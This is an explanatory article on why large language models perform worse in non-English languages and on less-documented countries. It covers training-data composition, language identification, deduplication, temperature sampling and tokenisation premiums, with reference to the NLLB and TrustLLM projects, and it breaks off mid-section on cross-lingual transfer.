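# Language and culture gaps in large language models, and the No Language Left Behind and TrustLLM projects

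## What a language gap is, and the two projects in outline

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and then adjusted to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. These models work best in English and a few other languages, and they know most about the places that web pages in those languages cover most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes English's lead to training data that comes mostly from Western sources, and adds that the models' cultural knowledge is uneven too. A language gap is the drop in quality when people write to a model in another language, or ask it about a country that English sources seldom describe. Two large projects have tried to narrow this gap. Meta's No Language Left Behind (NLLB) built a translation system for 200 languages, and TrustLLM, a research project with European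 Union funding, set out to build general-purpose models for the Germanic languages.

A question about a Nigerian health survey shows the gap on a small scale. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for the age range of the women in the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey, which was 15 to 49 years. All eight models answered correctly in English, seven in Nigerian Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yorùbá.

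A wrong answer in Yorùbá could have three causes. The model may misread the Yorùbá. It may lack the fact, in which case asking in English would not help either. Or it may understand the question well enough but answer from another country's practice, such as the age band of an American survey. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a set of exam questions from 86 countries in 91 languages, draws the same distinction. For the survey question, language is the likely cause, because every model gave the fact in English. Other questions fail for other reasons and need different remedies.

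### Three failures and how to tell them apart

Language failure is easiest to see in small models and in languages with very little text. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave 200 ordinary Hausa prompts to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model developed in China. An automatic judge rated the language of 73% of the replies as low quality. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports worse failures in Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken in the Lake Chad region. In many cases, LLMs asked to translate medical conversations fabricated the entire conversation.

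The loss is smaller in stronger models, and measuring it takes a controlled experiment. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models a passage and questions about it. They changed only the language of the passage, keeping the content, questions and expected answers fixed and having the models always reply in English. Across 16 languages, scores were about 17% below the English score. Since the passage contained the answer, missing knowledge cannot explain much of that drop.

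To isolate knowledge failure, Afolabi and colleagues varied the country as well as the language, asking the models the same 100 questions about official statistics for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the models averaged 20% on Nigeria and 49 to 50% on the other two. They also repeated the Nigerian-language questions but requested replies in English. Accuracy changed by less than 2 points in every language, so trouble phrasing a reply was not the cause. The test is narrow, since 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from a single survey report. One of the same models, Claude Opus 5, scored 96% on questions about culture across 54 African countries, so the size of the knowledge failure depends heavily on the questions asked.

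Romanou and colleagues sort facts by how closely they are tied to a place. Physical laws are the same everywhere, while speed limits and voting ages vary by country. Major historical events concern one region, but English reference works cover them. Folk practices, local cooking and minor historical figures also concern one region, but little about them exists outside its own language or specialist regional sources. Local knowledge means facts and customs of this last kind.

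The speed limit question is harder because the answer depends on the country, and a question in Spanish or Arabic does not identify the country. Giving the American limit anyway assumes that the user lives in the United States. The same habit does more harm when the question is about customs or asks for advice.

*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes a chatbot that gave Indian women information on sexual and reproductive health in their own languages. Graders marked its replies against HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical test conversations and scoring rules. Indian dietary advice lost marks because it did not match a list of fish on the US market, and advice on breastfeeding lost marks for leaving out US federal law. The advice suited the chatbot's users, so the fault lay in the test's bias towards US answers. *CCBENCH* (2026) found the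 same kind of bias in models, whose answers to health questions rarely included the practices that a user's background called for and defaulted to generic or Western advice.

A model's default viewpoint is not always Western. In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) had people sort GPT-4's wrong answers to questions about everyday life. Among the wrong answers about North Korea that reflected another country's viewpoint, most reflected South Korea's. For Azerbaijan, many reflected other countries in the Caucasus, and a few replies were in Turkish. GPT-4 is long out of date, but it is worth checking whether newer models also treat a poorly documented society as if it were a better-documented neighbour. The wider term for such patterns is cultural bias, a systematic tilt in a model's facts, assumptions, values or stereotypes towards some societies at the expense of others.

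Language ability and knowledge of a country do not always go together. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models of the GPT-4 generation often did better on facts about China, India and Japan than on facts about Germany or Spain, although they did poorly in Chinese and Hindi. When a model is fluent in a language but lacks knowledge of the country, the problem is harder to notice, because a fluent reply looks competent. *MSQA* (2026) calls this the "Illusion of Cultural Alignment". *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers, concludes that multilingual ability is "necessary but not sufficient" for cultural competence. "Necessary" seems a little strong, since a model can state facts about India in English, but people who write in Hindi do need a model that works in Hindi.

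In practice, the failures also occur together. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) compared replies to the same general requests for advice in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese, and found that their quality and cultural content varied with the language. Changing the language a model is used in therefore changes the society its replies reflect, but only partly. According to *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), recent models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 understate how much everyday norms differ between societies. Prompting in the local language reduced that shortfall by 22% to 69%, depending on the model.

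### How a general model and a translation model learn

An LLM reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, written P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁). It then selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers fix the set of tokens before training, and if they base it mainly on English, text in other languages breaks into more tokens. Da Silva and Eicher note that this makes the same content slower and more expensive to process.

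Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, and people rank its replies so that further training can favour the kind they prefer. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that these rankings reflect the outlook of the people who make them, and that managers or clients often decide which values the rankings should reward. Most of a model's language ability and factual knowledge presumably comes from pretraining, while its norms can come from either stage.

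All the languages share one network, which can help or hurt the model's performance in each. Cross-lingual transfer is improvement in one language that comes from training on another, and related languages benefit most. Nigerian Pidgin has only about 1,600 Wikipedia articles, fewer than Yorùbá has. Yet on the Nigerian questions in NaijaFacts, the models scored under 3 points lower in Pidgin than in English, compared with 9 points lower in Yorùbá. Afolabi and colleagues attribute this to Pidgin's descent from English. Interference is the opposite effect, where a model performs worse in one language because that language shares the model's capacity with others.

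A translation model learns from narrower material, called parallel text or bitext, which consists of sentences paired with their translations. For many small languages, the main source is the Christian Bible. *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024), the main scientific account of NLLB, describes the task as maximising P(T | S, ℓₛ, ℓₜ), the probability of the correct translation T given a source sentence S, its language ℓₛ and the target language ℓₜ. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the source tokens into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers that each represent a token in its context). The other half, the decoder, writes the translation token by token, using those vectors and the tokens it has already written.

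A general LLM also writes token by token, and it can translate on request. A translation model only has to express the meaning of a source sentence in another language, but a question such as the one about the Nigerian survey gives the LLM no source sentence that contains the answer. The LLM has to get the answer from its training or from supplied documents.

Researchers compare systems of both types on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. NLLB's benchmark, FLORES-200 (now FLORES+), has English sentences with human translations into about 200 languages, so it can test translation in some 40,000 directions. Automatic scores measure how much a machine translation overlaps with the human one. BLEU counts shared words, spBLEU counts shared tokens, and chrF++ counts shared characters and words.

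### Which languages are low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train on. Researchers set the threshold in several ways. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts 2,485 languages into six classes by how much labelled and raw text each has. It measures text that people have labelled for a task by the number of datasets in the catalogues of two distributors, LDC and ELRA, and raw text by the number of Wikipedia pages.

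| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Greenlandic, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao, Irish |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Afrikaans, Hebrew |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Dutch, Korean |
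| 5 | The Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, German, Japanese |

Nearly nine in ten of these languages fall into class 0, where there is virtually no raw text to learn from. (The figure for class 3 is the remainder after subtracting the other classes from the total.)

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much data it has. Joshi and colleagues compare Dutch, with about 29 million native speakers, and Somali, with about 18 million. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles, or one for every 15 or so speakers, while Somali had 5,500, or one for every 3,300. The two catalogues held 69 items with Dutch data and 2 with Somali. Wealth seems to account for part of the difference. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (Ranathunga and de Silva, 2022) reports a moderate correlation, 0.56, between the number of Wikipedia articles in a language and the economic output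 of its speakers.

The same researchers show that the classes are rough. Gujarati, which has 56 million native speakers and is supported by Google Translate, is in class 1 with Gorontalo, an endangered Indonesian language that has 1 million speakers and is not supported. When Ranathunga and de Silva added datasets from Hugging Face, a free public repository, 87 languages changed class, 84 of them upwards. Azerbaijani moved from class 1 to class 4. The classes still predict performance to some extent. In da Silva and Eicher's experiment, languages in lower classes tended to show larger losses in comprehension (a rank correlation of −0.59 over 16 languages), although Swahili did better than Portuguese.

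NLLB uses a simpler test suited to translation. Costa-jussà and colleagues treat a language as high-resource if they have at least one million sentences of parallel text pairing it with some other language, and as low-resource otherwise. They call it "very low-resource" if they have under 100,000 sentences across all pairings. This test can disagree with the Joshi classes, because a language can have a large Wikipedia but few translated sentences. Both leave out some of what holds a language back. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) collects other definitions, which include the lack of a stable spelling, of electronic dictionaries and of trained linguists.

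### The two projects

Meta's researchers released NLLB-200 in 2022 and described it in *Nature* in 2024. They aimed to build a single model that translates directly between any two of 200 languages, three quarters of them low-resource. Costa-jussà and colleagues report an average improvement of 44% in BLEU over the best earlier systems. They made the model, data and code free for non-commercial use, and within four months the model was the third most used translation engine among Wikipedia's editors. Meta released a successor for 1,600 languages in 2026.

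Linköping University in Sweden coordinated TrustLLM, which ran from 1 November 2023 to 31 October 2026 with funding from the EU's Horizon Europe research programme. The main objective, according to the university's *TrustLLM* page, is an open, trustworthy and sustainable LLM "initially targeting the Germanic languages", which include German, Dutch, Swedish and Icelandic. The model is intended for general use, including assistants, text processing and information extraction. The partners also wanted to produce a blueprint for other language families and reduce Europe's dependence on foreign AI.

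A translation model and a general model address different parts of the problem. Suppose a Yorùbá speaker has a question translated into English, puts it to a strong LLM and has the reply translated back. Good translation fixes the language failure, but it doesn't help the models that scored 20% on Nigerian statistics in English, and it doesn't change the English-language model's assumptions about its user.

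Translating a question into English can lose facts. In INCLUDE-2.0, all four leading commercial models did better on region-specific questions in the original language than in English translation, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. Eighteen of the twenty models with downloadable weights did better in English, by up to 11 points, so translation might well help them. GPT-5.5 produced the translations without a full human check, and some of the commercial models' loss may come from its errors, though a real translation service would make errors too.

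A general model can in principle learn a language together with its speakers' facts and norms from text that local people wrote, but only if enough of that text exists. TrustLLM started with the Germanic languages, which include German in class 5 and Dutch in class 4. Somali, which has 5,500 Wikipedia articles, is one of NLLB's languages but is not Germanic.

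## Which languages the training text is in

Estimates of how much of the web is in English differ by a factor of more than two. According to W3Techs' *Usage of English as content language broken down by ranking* (2026), 49.7% of the websites whose language the survey could determine used English in May 2026, as did 59.8% of the 1,000 most popular. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) similarly puts English at nearly half of all web addresses. It also finds that languages of low- and middle-income countries, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers, are underrepresented relative to their number of speakers. But *www state of multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, puts English at only 20% of web pages, just ahead of Chinese at 19%. Most of the difference is presumably due to how multilingual websites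 are counted. Such a site can count once, under its main language, or once for every language it offers, which lowers the English share.

Many language model developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges a long-standing bias towards English in its data. For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) processed nearly 100 crawls from the archive, dating from 2013 to April 2024, and found that about 40% of the documents were in English.

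Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automated analysis of Common Crawl's statistics, found that 122 languages each had less than 0.1% of the pages in the August 2026 crawl. Gujarati, which has tens of millions of native speakers, had 0.0127%, or about one page in 7,900. Amharic, with about 35 million, had 0.0046%, or one page in 22,000. Kashmiri has several million speakers, but its share rounded to 0.0000%, which means fewer than one page in two million. The total of 1.7 billion native speakers is a rough estimate because the analysis could trace speaker numbers for only seven of the 122 languages.

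These shares also depend on the software that labels each page's language. Thom Vaughan, an engineer at Common Crawl, says it can identify 160 languages. People speak more than 7,000, so the statistics cannot show how much text most languages have.

### The mix in disclosed training sets

Most leading models are closed or reveal little about their training data (*EuroLLM-22B*, 2026), so the best evidence comes from open projects. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the largest public collection of multilingual training text and compares it with others, including FineWeb (English) and its companion FineWeb2 (all other languages). *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) documents a Swiss model for which about 40% of the training text is in languages other than English. EuroLLM covers all 24 official languages of the European Union and 11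 others. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) presents a model from the Latvian company Tilde with a deliberately smaller share of English.

| Collection or model | Tokens | Languages | English share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb and FineWeb2 | 22 trillion | over 1,000 | 78% |
| Apertus | 15 trillion | 1,811 | about 60% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 30 trillion | nearly 200 | 55% |
| EuroLLM | 4 trillion | 35 | about 50% |
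| TildeOpen | 2 trillion | 34 | 20% |

The shares are only roughly comparable. TildeOpen's total includes computer code and mathematics, for example, while the Apertus figure covers ordinary text.

The text in languages other than English is unevenly divided too. HPLT 3.0 has 16 trillion tokens of English, 584 billion of French, 73 billion of Finnish and 3.2 billion of Basque. Bergmanis and colleagues report that five large Western European languages make up 27% of EuroLLM's training data, six large languages such as Chinese and Hindi 14%, and all the other European languages together 9%.

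The number of languages in a dataset can also be misleading, because many of them may have very little text. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of a language and a script (Arabic in Latin letters counts separately from Arabic in Arabic letters). Only 1,226 of them have more than 100 documents, and 203 have at least 10,000. Apertus takes most of its multilingual text from FineWeb2, so it can have learned very little of hundreds of its 1,811 languages.

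### From crawl to corpus

To turn a crawl into training text, developers extract the text from each page, identify its language, remove duplicates and filter out poor material, though not always in that order. Small languages can lose text at several of these steps. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the full technical report on NLLB, warns that these losses compound and affect some languages far more than others.

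A crawler starts from known addresses and follows links, so some text never enters the crawl. Common Crawl has asked speakers of other languages to suggest websites. By Vaughan's count, 67 people had contributed and the project had added over 4,700 addresses. The additions could help a great deal for a language with a few dozen websites, but they are very few compared with the 5 billion documents in FineWeb2.

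Language identification is probably the most damaging step. A classifier estimates each document's language, usually from short runs of letters, and can choose only among the languages it has labels for. One widely used classifier has 176 labels, while GlotLID, which Penedo and colleagues chose, has 1,880. A document in a language without a label is either discarded or placed in another language's corpus.

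Classifiers also do much worse on real web pages than on clean test sentences. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 80 volunteers to label web text in 109 languages, then tested eight classifiers on it. They report F1 scores, which combine how much of a language's text a classifier finds with how often its labels are right. For the languages it covers, GlotLID averaged 96.5 on FLORES+ and 68.6 on the web text. Even the lower score may be too high, because the researchers used existing classifiers, including GlotLID, to select the text for labelling, so pages that all of these tools miss could not enter the test. On a combined test of African languages, GPT-5, a general LLM, scored 66.6 and GlotLID scored 90.6.

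A classifier also gives each label a confidence score, and developers discard documents below some threshold. Older collections often applied one threshold to every language. Penedo and colleagues instead trained small models on text that they had cut at different thresholds. Arabic and Russian did best with thresholds above 0.8, and Swahili with one of about 0.3. Even the low Swahili threshold removed almost 65% of the documents with that label. From these experiments they derived a rule:

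threshold = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}}

For each language, the rule sets the threshold one standard deviation below the median of that language's confidence scores, but never under 0.3 or over 0.9.

### Why a small corpus can be mostly in the wrong language

A language classifier with a very low error rate can still fill a small language's corpus with text in other languages. Suppose one in 100,000 sentences on the web is in a particular language. The classifier finds all of them, but it also wrongly assigns one in 10,000 other sentences to that language. Ten million sentences from the web would then yield 100 correct sentences and about 1,000 wrong ones, so about 91% of the collected sentences would be in other languages.

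The general formula for the correct share of a corpus is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the language's share of the web, r is the proportion of its sentences that the classifier finds, and f is the false-positive rate, the proportion of other sentences that it wrongly accepts. To make nine in ten sentences correct in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 900,000. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured an average of 0.006% for GlotLID across 1,351 languages, or about 1 in 17,000. At that rate, six in seven of the sentences would still be wrong. A benchmark with equal numbers of sentences per language hides the problem, because no language in it is rare.

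False positives come mainly from large languages that resemble the small one. Penedo and colleagues report that such text sometimes makes up more than 90% of a small language's corpus. Oepen and colleagues had native or fluent speakers read samples in 23 languages. They estimated that 66% to 75% of the documents in the Bosnian set were in another language, mostly Serbian. For Asturian, spoken in northern Spain, the estimate was 19% to 31%, and the other language was often Spanish. The estimate was 4% to 11% for Yorùbá and low for most of the other languages.

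Bosnian and Serbian speakers understand each other easily, so a model could still learn usable Bosnian from Serbian text mislabelled as Bosnian. But it would probably learn more about places and institutions in Serbia than in Bosnia. Errors in language identification can therefore leave gaps in a model's knowledge even when they do little harm to its fluency.

Penedo and colleagues tried to clean their corpora using lists of words that are common in one language and rare in others. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the listed words. For those languages, the researchers removed such documents unless the web address pointed to the language. This exception protected languages such as English-based pidgins, which have few words distinctive enough to list. In a manual check of three languages, the filtering improved precision by almost 30%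 for some.

### Duplicates and quality filters

Deduplication removes near-identical documents. The usual method, MinHash, groups documents that share many short sequences of words, so developers can keep one from each group. Penedo and colleagues found that this generally improved their models, though the size of the improvement had no clear relation to how much text a language had. Deduplication also reduces the share of text that comes from a few large sources. In HPLT 2.0, more than 20 language sets drew at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia. After Oepen and colleagues introduced stricter deduplication in version 3.0, only seven did.

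Removing duplicates can still shrink the share of small languages relative to English, because developers do it differently for different languages. To save computing time, Oepen and colleagues removed duplicate English, Russian and Chinese documents only within each crawl, but removed duplicates in other languages across all crawls. An English page that appears in ten crawls can therefore stay in the collection ten times, while a Basque page stays only once.

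FineWeb, which is in English, was also deduplicated less widely than the multilingual FineWeb2, but for a different reason. Its developers argued that wider deduplication could lower the quality of English text. English made up about 40% of the documents in the original crawls, but in later versions of the two finished collections combined, it accounts for 24 billion of 29 billion documents, or 83%. Different filters and crawl dates must explain some of the increase, but much of it is probably due to repeated copies of English pages.

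Quality filters are meant to remove menus, spam and gibberish. They typically check how often a document repeats itself, the average length of its words, and whether it contains enough of the language's most common words. Thresholds set for English work poorly for other languages, since Chinese words are shorter on average and German words are longer. Penedo and colleagues calculated thresholds from each language's own text, and trained 207 small models to choose between methods. For some languages, the reference text from Wikipedia and other sources contained so much English that English words appeared on the lists of common words.

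Models trained on FineWeb2 outperformed those trained on earlier multilingual collections in 11 of the 14 languages the team tested. Collections built for a single language by specialists, often native speakers, sometimes produced even better models.

More selective filters use a trained model to score each document, and small languages seldom have one. Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied such a filter to the 20 languages with the most text and, for the early stages of training, kept the best third. To preserve the natural proportions between languages, they also kept a random third of the text in each remaining language, which reduced the amount of text without improving its quality. EuroLLM's filter covers more languages, but its developers trained it on translated quality ratings from a system for English educational text, so its standard for a good document comes from English.

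### Scripture, formal prose and machine translation

The text that survives these steps often comes from a narrow range of sources. Penedo and colleagues found that 1,320 of their 1,868 language and script combinations (70%) drew more than half of their documents from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. In HPLT 3.0, biblical websites supply more than half of the documents in up to 25 sets, especially those for African languages.

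This is partly because many languages have little online besides religious text, and partly because of the classifiers that identify the language of web pages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that classifiers with wide coverage are trained mainly on religious text for most small languages, and that GlotLID is biased towards religious text when it sorts web pages. A classifier trained on scripture may miss a football forum in the same language, which keeps the forum out of the corpora that developers could use to train a better classifier.

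*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), the paper on NLLB's successor, reports that collections such as FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0 contain too much formal and religious writing and too little dialect and colloquial language. More web text would not necessarily correct this, as large languages have a different imbalance. In HPLT 3.0, news reports are generally the most common type of text, but in the larger European languages descriptions of things for sale are about as common or more so.

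A Bible translation can teach a model grammar and vocabulary, but it contains almost no local knowledge. A model that learned Yorùbá mainly from scripture might write it passably but have no source of information about the Nigerian health survey or how people in Lagos or Ibadan live now.

Machine-translated web pages have a similar weakness, and their language is often poor as well. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) found that the more languages a sentence appeared in online, the worse its translations were, which suggests that machines produced most of them. In lower-resource languages that translation software covers, such text makes up a large fraction of the web text. It tends to be short and predictable. A limited investigation traced much of it to low-quality English pages that website owners had probably written and translated to earn advertising revenue.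 A model trained on these pages learns a lower-resource language from the output of old translation software, and most of the subject matter comes from English.

Languages that translation software did not cover had some protection from machine-translated training text. In 2022, commercial services lacked most of the languages that *No Language Left Behind* focused on, though the paper says its training data probably still included some machine translation. NLLB has since weakened that protection. Wikipedia's editors were soon using it for 3.8% of the translations they published, according to Costa-jussà and colleagues. Only 0.13% of the articles translated with it were later deleted, the lowest rate of any translation service there. The low deletion rate may reflect good translations, but in a small-language edition it could also mean that few editors were available to check them.

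Machine-translated text is hard to filter out. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) explains that the quality of machine translation in low-resource languages varies with the language, subject and translation system, so the signs of it are inconsistent. Detectors trained on one subject or system often fail on another. Splitting longer texts into chunks helped in many settings but did not remove the problem. Two people who checked Czech documents for HPLT 3.0 also disagreed. One marked 34% as unnatural, a category that includes obvious machine translation, and the other marked 1%.

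Developers also add machine-translated text on purpose. Oepen and colleagues translate high-quality English documents to create more training text for underrepresented languages. These translations should be better material than advertising spam and may well help with fluency, but they carry over the topics and assumptions of the English originals.

### Temperature sampling and the cost of repetition

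Developers do not have to train on languages in the proportions they find. With temperature sampling, they draw more often from small languages and less often from large ones. If a language l has share p of the data, the probability of drawing a sentence from it is

q(l) = p(l)^(1/T) / Σ p(k)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the languages k and makes the probabilities add up to 1. At a temperature T of 1, the proportions stay as they are. As T rises, they move towards equal shares.

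Costa-jussà and colleagues used this method for the training data of NLLB's language classifier. English made up 10.1% of that data, and Minangkabau, an Indonesian language, made up 0.06% in Latin script. The ratio between them was about 168 to 1. The best results came with 1/T = 0.3, which reduces the ratio to 168^0.3, or about 4.7 to 1. Other temperatures would have given these ratios:

| Temperature T | Exponent 1/T | English to Minangkabau |
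|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 168 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 13 to 1 |
| 3.3 | 0.3 | 4.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.8 to 1 |

Sampling creates no new text. At the chosen setting, an average Minangkabau sentence comes up about 36 times as often as an average English one. A classifier can tolerate a lot of repetition because it only has to learn which letter patterns mark a language. A language model has more to learn from each passage, and with enough repetition it starts to overfit, memorising the text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new sentences. Costa-jussà and colleagues also observed overfitting in NLLB's translation model for language pairs with little data. When the total amount of training is fixed, every repeated passage also takes the place of new text in some other language.

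TildeOpen shows how a developer can limit both drawbacks. Bergmanis and colleagues repeated text in smaller languages up to 2.5 times. They cite earlier research suggesting that more repetition would be acceptable, but they kept some data back for later work on the model. Icelandic went from 1.7 billion tokens to 3.9 billion, and Latvian from 9.8 billion to 22.9 billion. Danish needed a factor of only 1.84 to reach 26.1 billion, about as many as Swedish had without repetition. The repetition added roughly 6% to the training data. English still had about 100 times as many tokens as Icelandic, down from about 230 times.

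To narrow the remaining gap, they changed the mix of languages during training. The first 7.5% of training drew evenly on the languages, the next 67.5% was closer to their natural proportions, and the final 25% was even again. The middle phase uses the large supply of text in languages such as English and German, while the even phases give smaller languages more weight. The even phases can only be approximately even for the smallest languages, because an equal split would give each language well over 10 billion tokens across the two phases, and Icelandic had 3.9 billion for the whole of training.

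In lower-resource languages, the resulting model made up to ten times fewer language errors than Gemma 2, a Google model of similar size, but Bergmanis and colleagues describe it as only on a par with similar models on tests of factual knowledge. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the schedule, because the models also differ in their data and in how they split text into tokens. Still, one would expect this pattern from repetition, since training again on the same Latvian text gives a model more practice in Latvian but no new facts about Latvia.

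## How uneven text becomes uneven performance

Before a model reads text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Most developers build this list with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes. It repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, adding each merged pair to the vocabulary until the list reaches its planned size. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) gives the example "she shakes shoes", where the first merge joins *s* and *h* and the second attaches the space before them.

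If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while text in a rare script may stay split into very small pieces. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, a plain Latin letter takes one byte and an Amharic character takes three. A single Amharic character missing from the vocabulary can therefore take three tokens.

### The token premium

The token premium measures this disadvantage:

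premium = tokens needed in a language / tokens needed for the same content in English

Suppose a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language, a premium of 3. Providers charge by the token, so the sentence costs three times as much to process in the other language. Models generate one token at a time, so producing it also takes about three times as long. The context window, the number of tokens a model can handle at once, also holds less text. A window of 120,000 tokens holds 6,000 such sentences in English but only 2,000 in the other language.

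Churchill and Skiena calculated premiums for ten tokenisers on the parallel sentences of FLORES-200. Three of the tokenisers show how much has changed, and for whom:

| Language | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.89 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Vietnamese | 2.47 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Hindi | 4.83 | 2.56 | 1.59 |
| Bengali | 5.89 | 5.85 | 1.72 |
| Telugu | 8.44 | 8.44 | 1.96 |
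| Shan (Myanmar) | 15.33 | 15.13 | 8.10 |

GPT-4o's tokeniser, which GPT-5 also uses, removed most of the disadvantage for large Indian languages, but Amharic still had a tokenisation premium of 5.91. Smaller languages in Latin script often have low premiums. Danish, Swedish and Norwegian do, so tokenisation disadvantages TrustLLM's languages much less than many of NLLB's.

People who run free models on their own computers may face a higher tokenization premium. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports a premium of 1.56 for Bengali with GPT-4o and about 4.5 with two downloadable models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. This is not true of all downloadable models. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) found that Google's Gemma 4 had the best of 11 tokenisers for African languages. Its figure for Amharic was 2.47, compared with 7.36 for GPT-5.

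Somide's figures compare tokens per word, which differs slightly from the premium defined above. They overstate the premium for a language that needs fewer words than English to say the same thing, and understate it for one that needs more. The measure works better for comparing two scripts of one language. With GPT-5's tokeniser, Bambara took 2.4 tokens per word in Latin letters and 10.9 in N'Ko, a West African script. Gemma 4 barely improved on that, although its vocabulary is about 30% larger than GPT-5's. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) likewise found that a larger vocabulary does not lower premiums by itself; it has to contain the right pieces of text.

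### How much the tokeniser affects quality

A high premium makes a model slower and more expensive to use, but it doesn't necessarily make the answers worse. Researchers separate the two effects by training models that differ only in their tokenisers.

Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training*, did this with partial funding from TrustLLM. They built 24 tokenisers, half from English text and half from English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, and trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on each. The cost of training on a given document is

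cost per word = cost per token × tokens per word

A larger vocabulary slightly raises the compute needed per token and usually lowers the number of tokens per document. In the worst pairing, training on German documents took 68% more compute with an English tokeniser than with a multilingual one. Using a multilingual tokeniser for English text took almost no extra compute. The multilingual models did best with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about three times what English alone needed.

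The effect on quality was smaller. Average accuracy across the multilingual tasks ranged from 39.4% to 41.4%, with the lowest score coming from the model that used the tokeniser from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Scores on single tasks varied more. On a French test of whether one sentence follows from another, they ranged from 37% to 49%, compared with 33% for guessing. Ali and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of this spread could be chance. The number of tokens per word did not reliably predict accuracy.

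A larger experiment suggests that the choice of tokeniser matters most for languages with little text. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, compared 54 tokenisers across 31 languages by measuring how well models of 1.27 billion parameters predicted text. The less training text a language had, the more its results varied with the tokeniser (a rank correlation of −0.52). Leaving a language out of the sample used to build the vocabulary made predictions worse in every language tested.

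Meister and colleagues gave small languages a larger share of that sample, first by making all shares equal and then by favouring the smallest languages. Both changes made predictions in lower-resource languages worse, especially when the model trained on repeated text. One possible reason is that a larger share gives a language longer tokens, each of which occurs less often. A model with little Icelandic text would then have fewer examples of each Icelandic token to learn from. If so, lowering the premium for a small language may make that language harder for the model to learn.

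Sixteen of the 54 tokenisers came first for at least one language, so developers who choose by average score end up with a tokeniser that is not the best for some languages.

### Transfer and interference in a shared network

Once text is split into tokens, the same network processes every language, using the same weights (parameters) to predict the next token. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights slightly, to make the token that actually came next more likely. An adjustment made for Swedish text therefore also changes the model's predictions in Danish, Yorùbá and every other language.

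A short calculation shows when this helps. Let L_a be the model's average prediction error in language a, and let g_a be its gradient, the direction in weight space in which that error rises fastest. Training on text in language b with step size η moves the weights by −ηg_b. For a small step, the error in language a changes by about

ΔL_a ≈ −η (g_a · g_b)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the error in language a falls, which is called cross-lingual transfer. If they point in opposing directions, the error rises, which is called interference. If they are unrelated, the error changes little.

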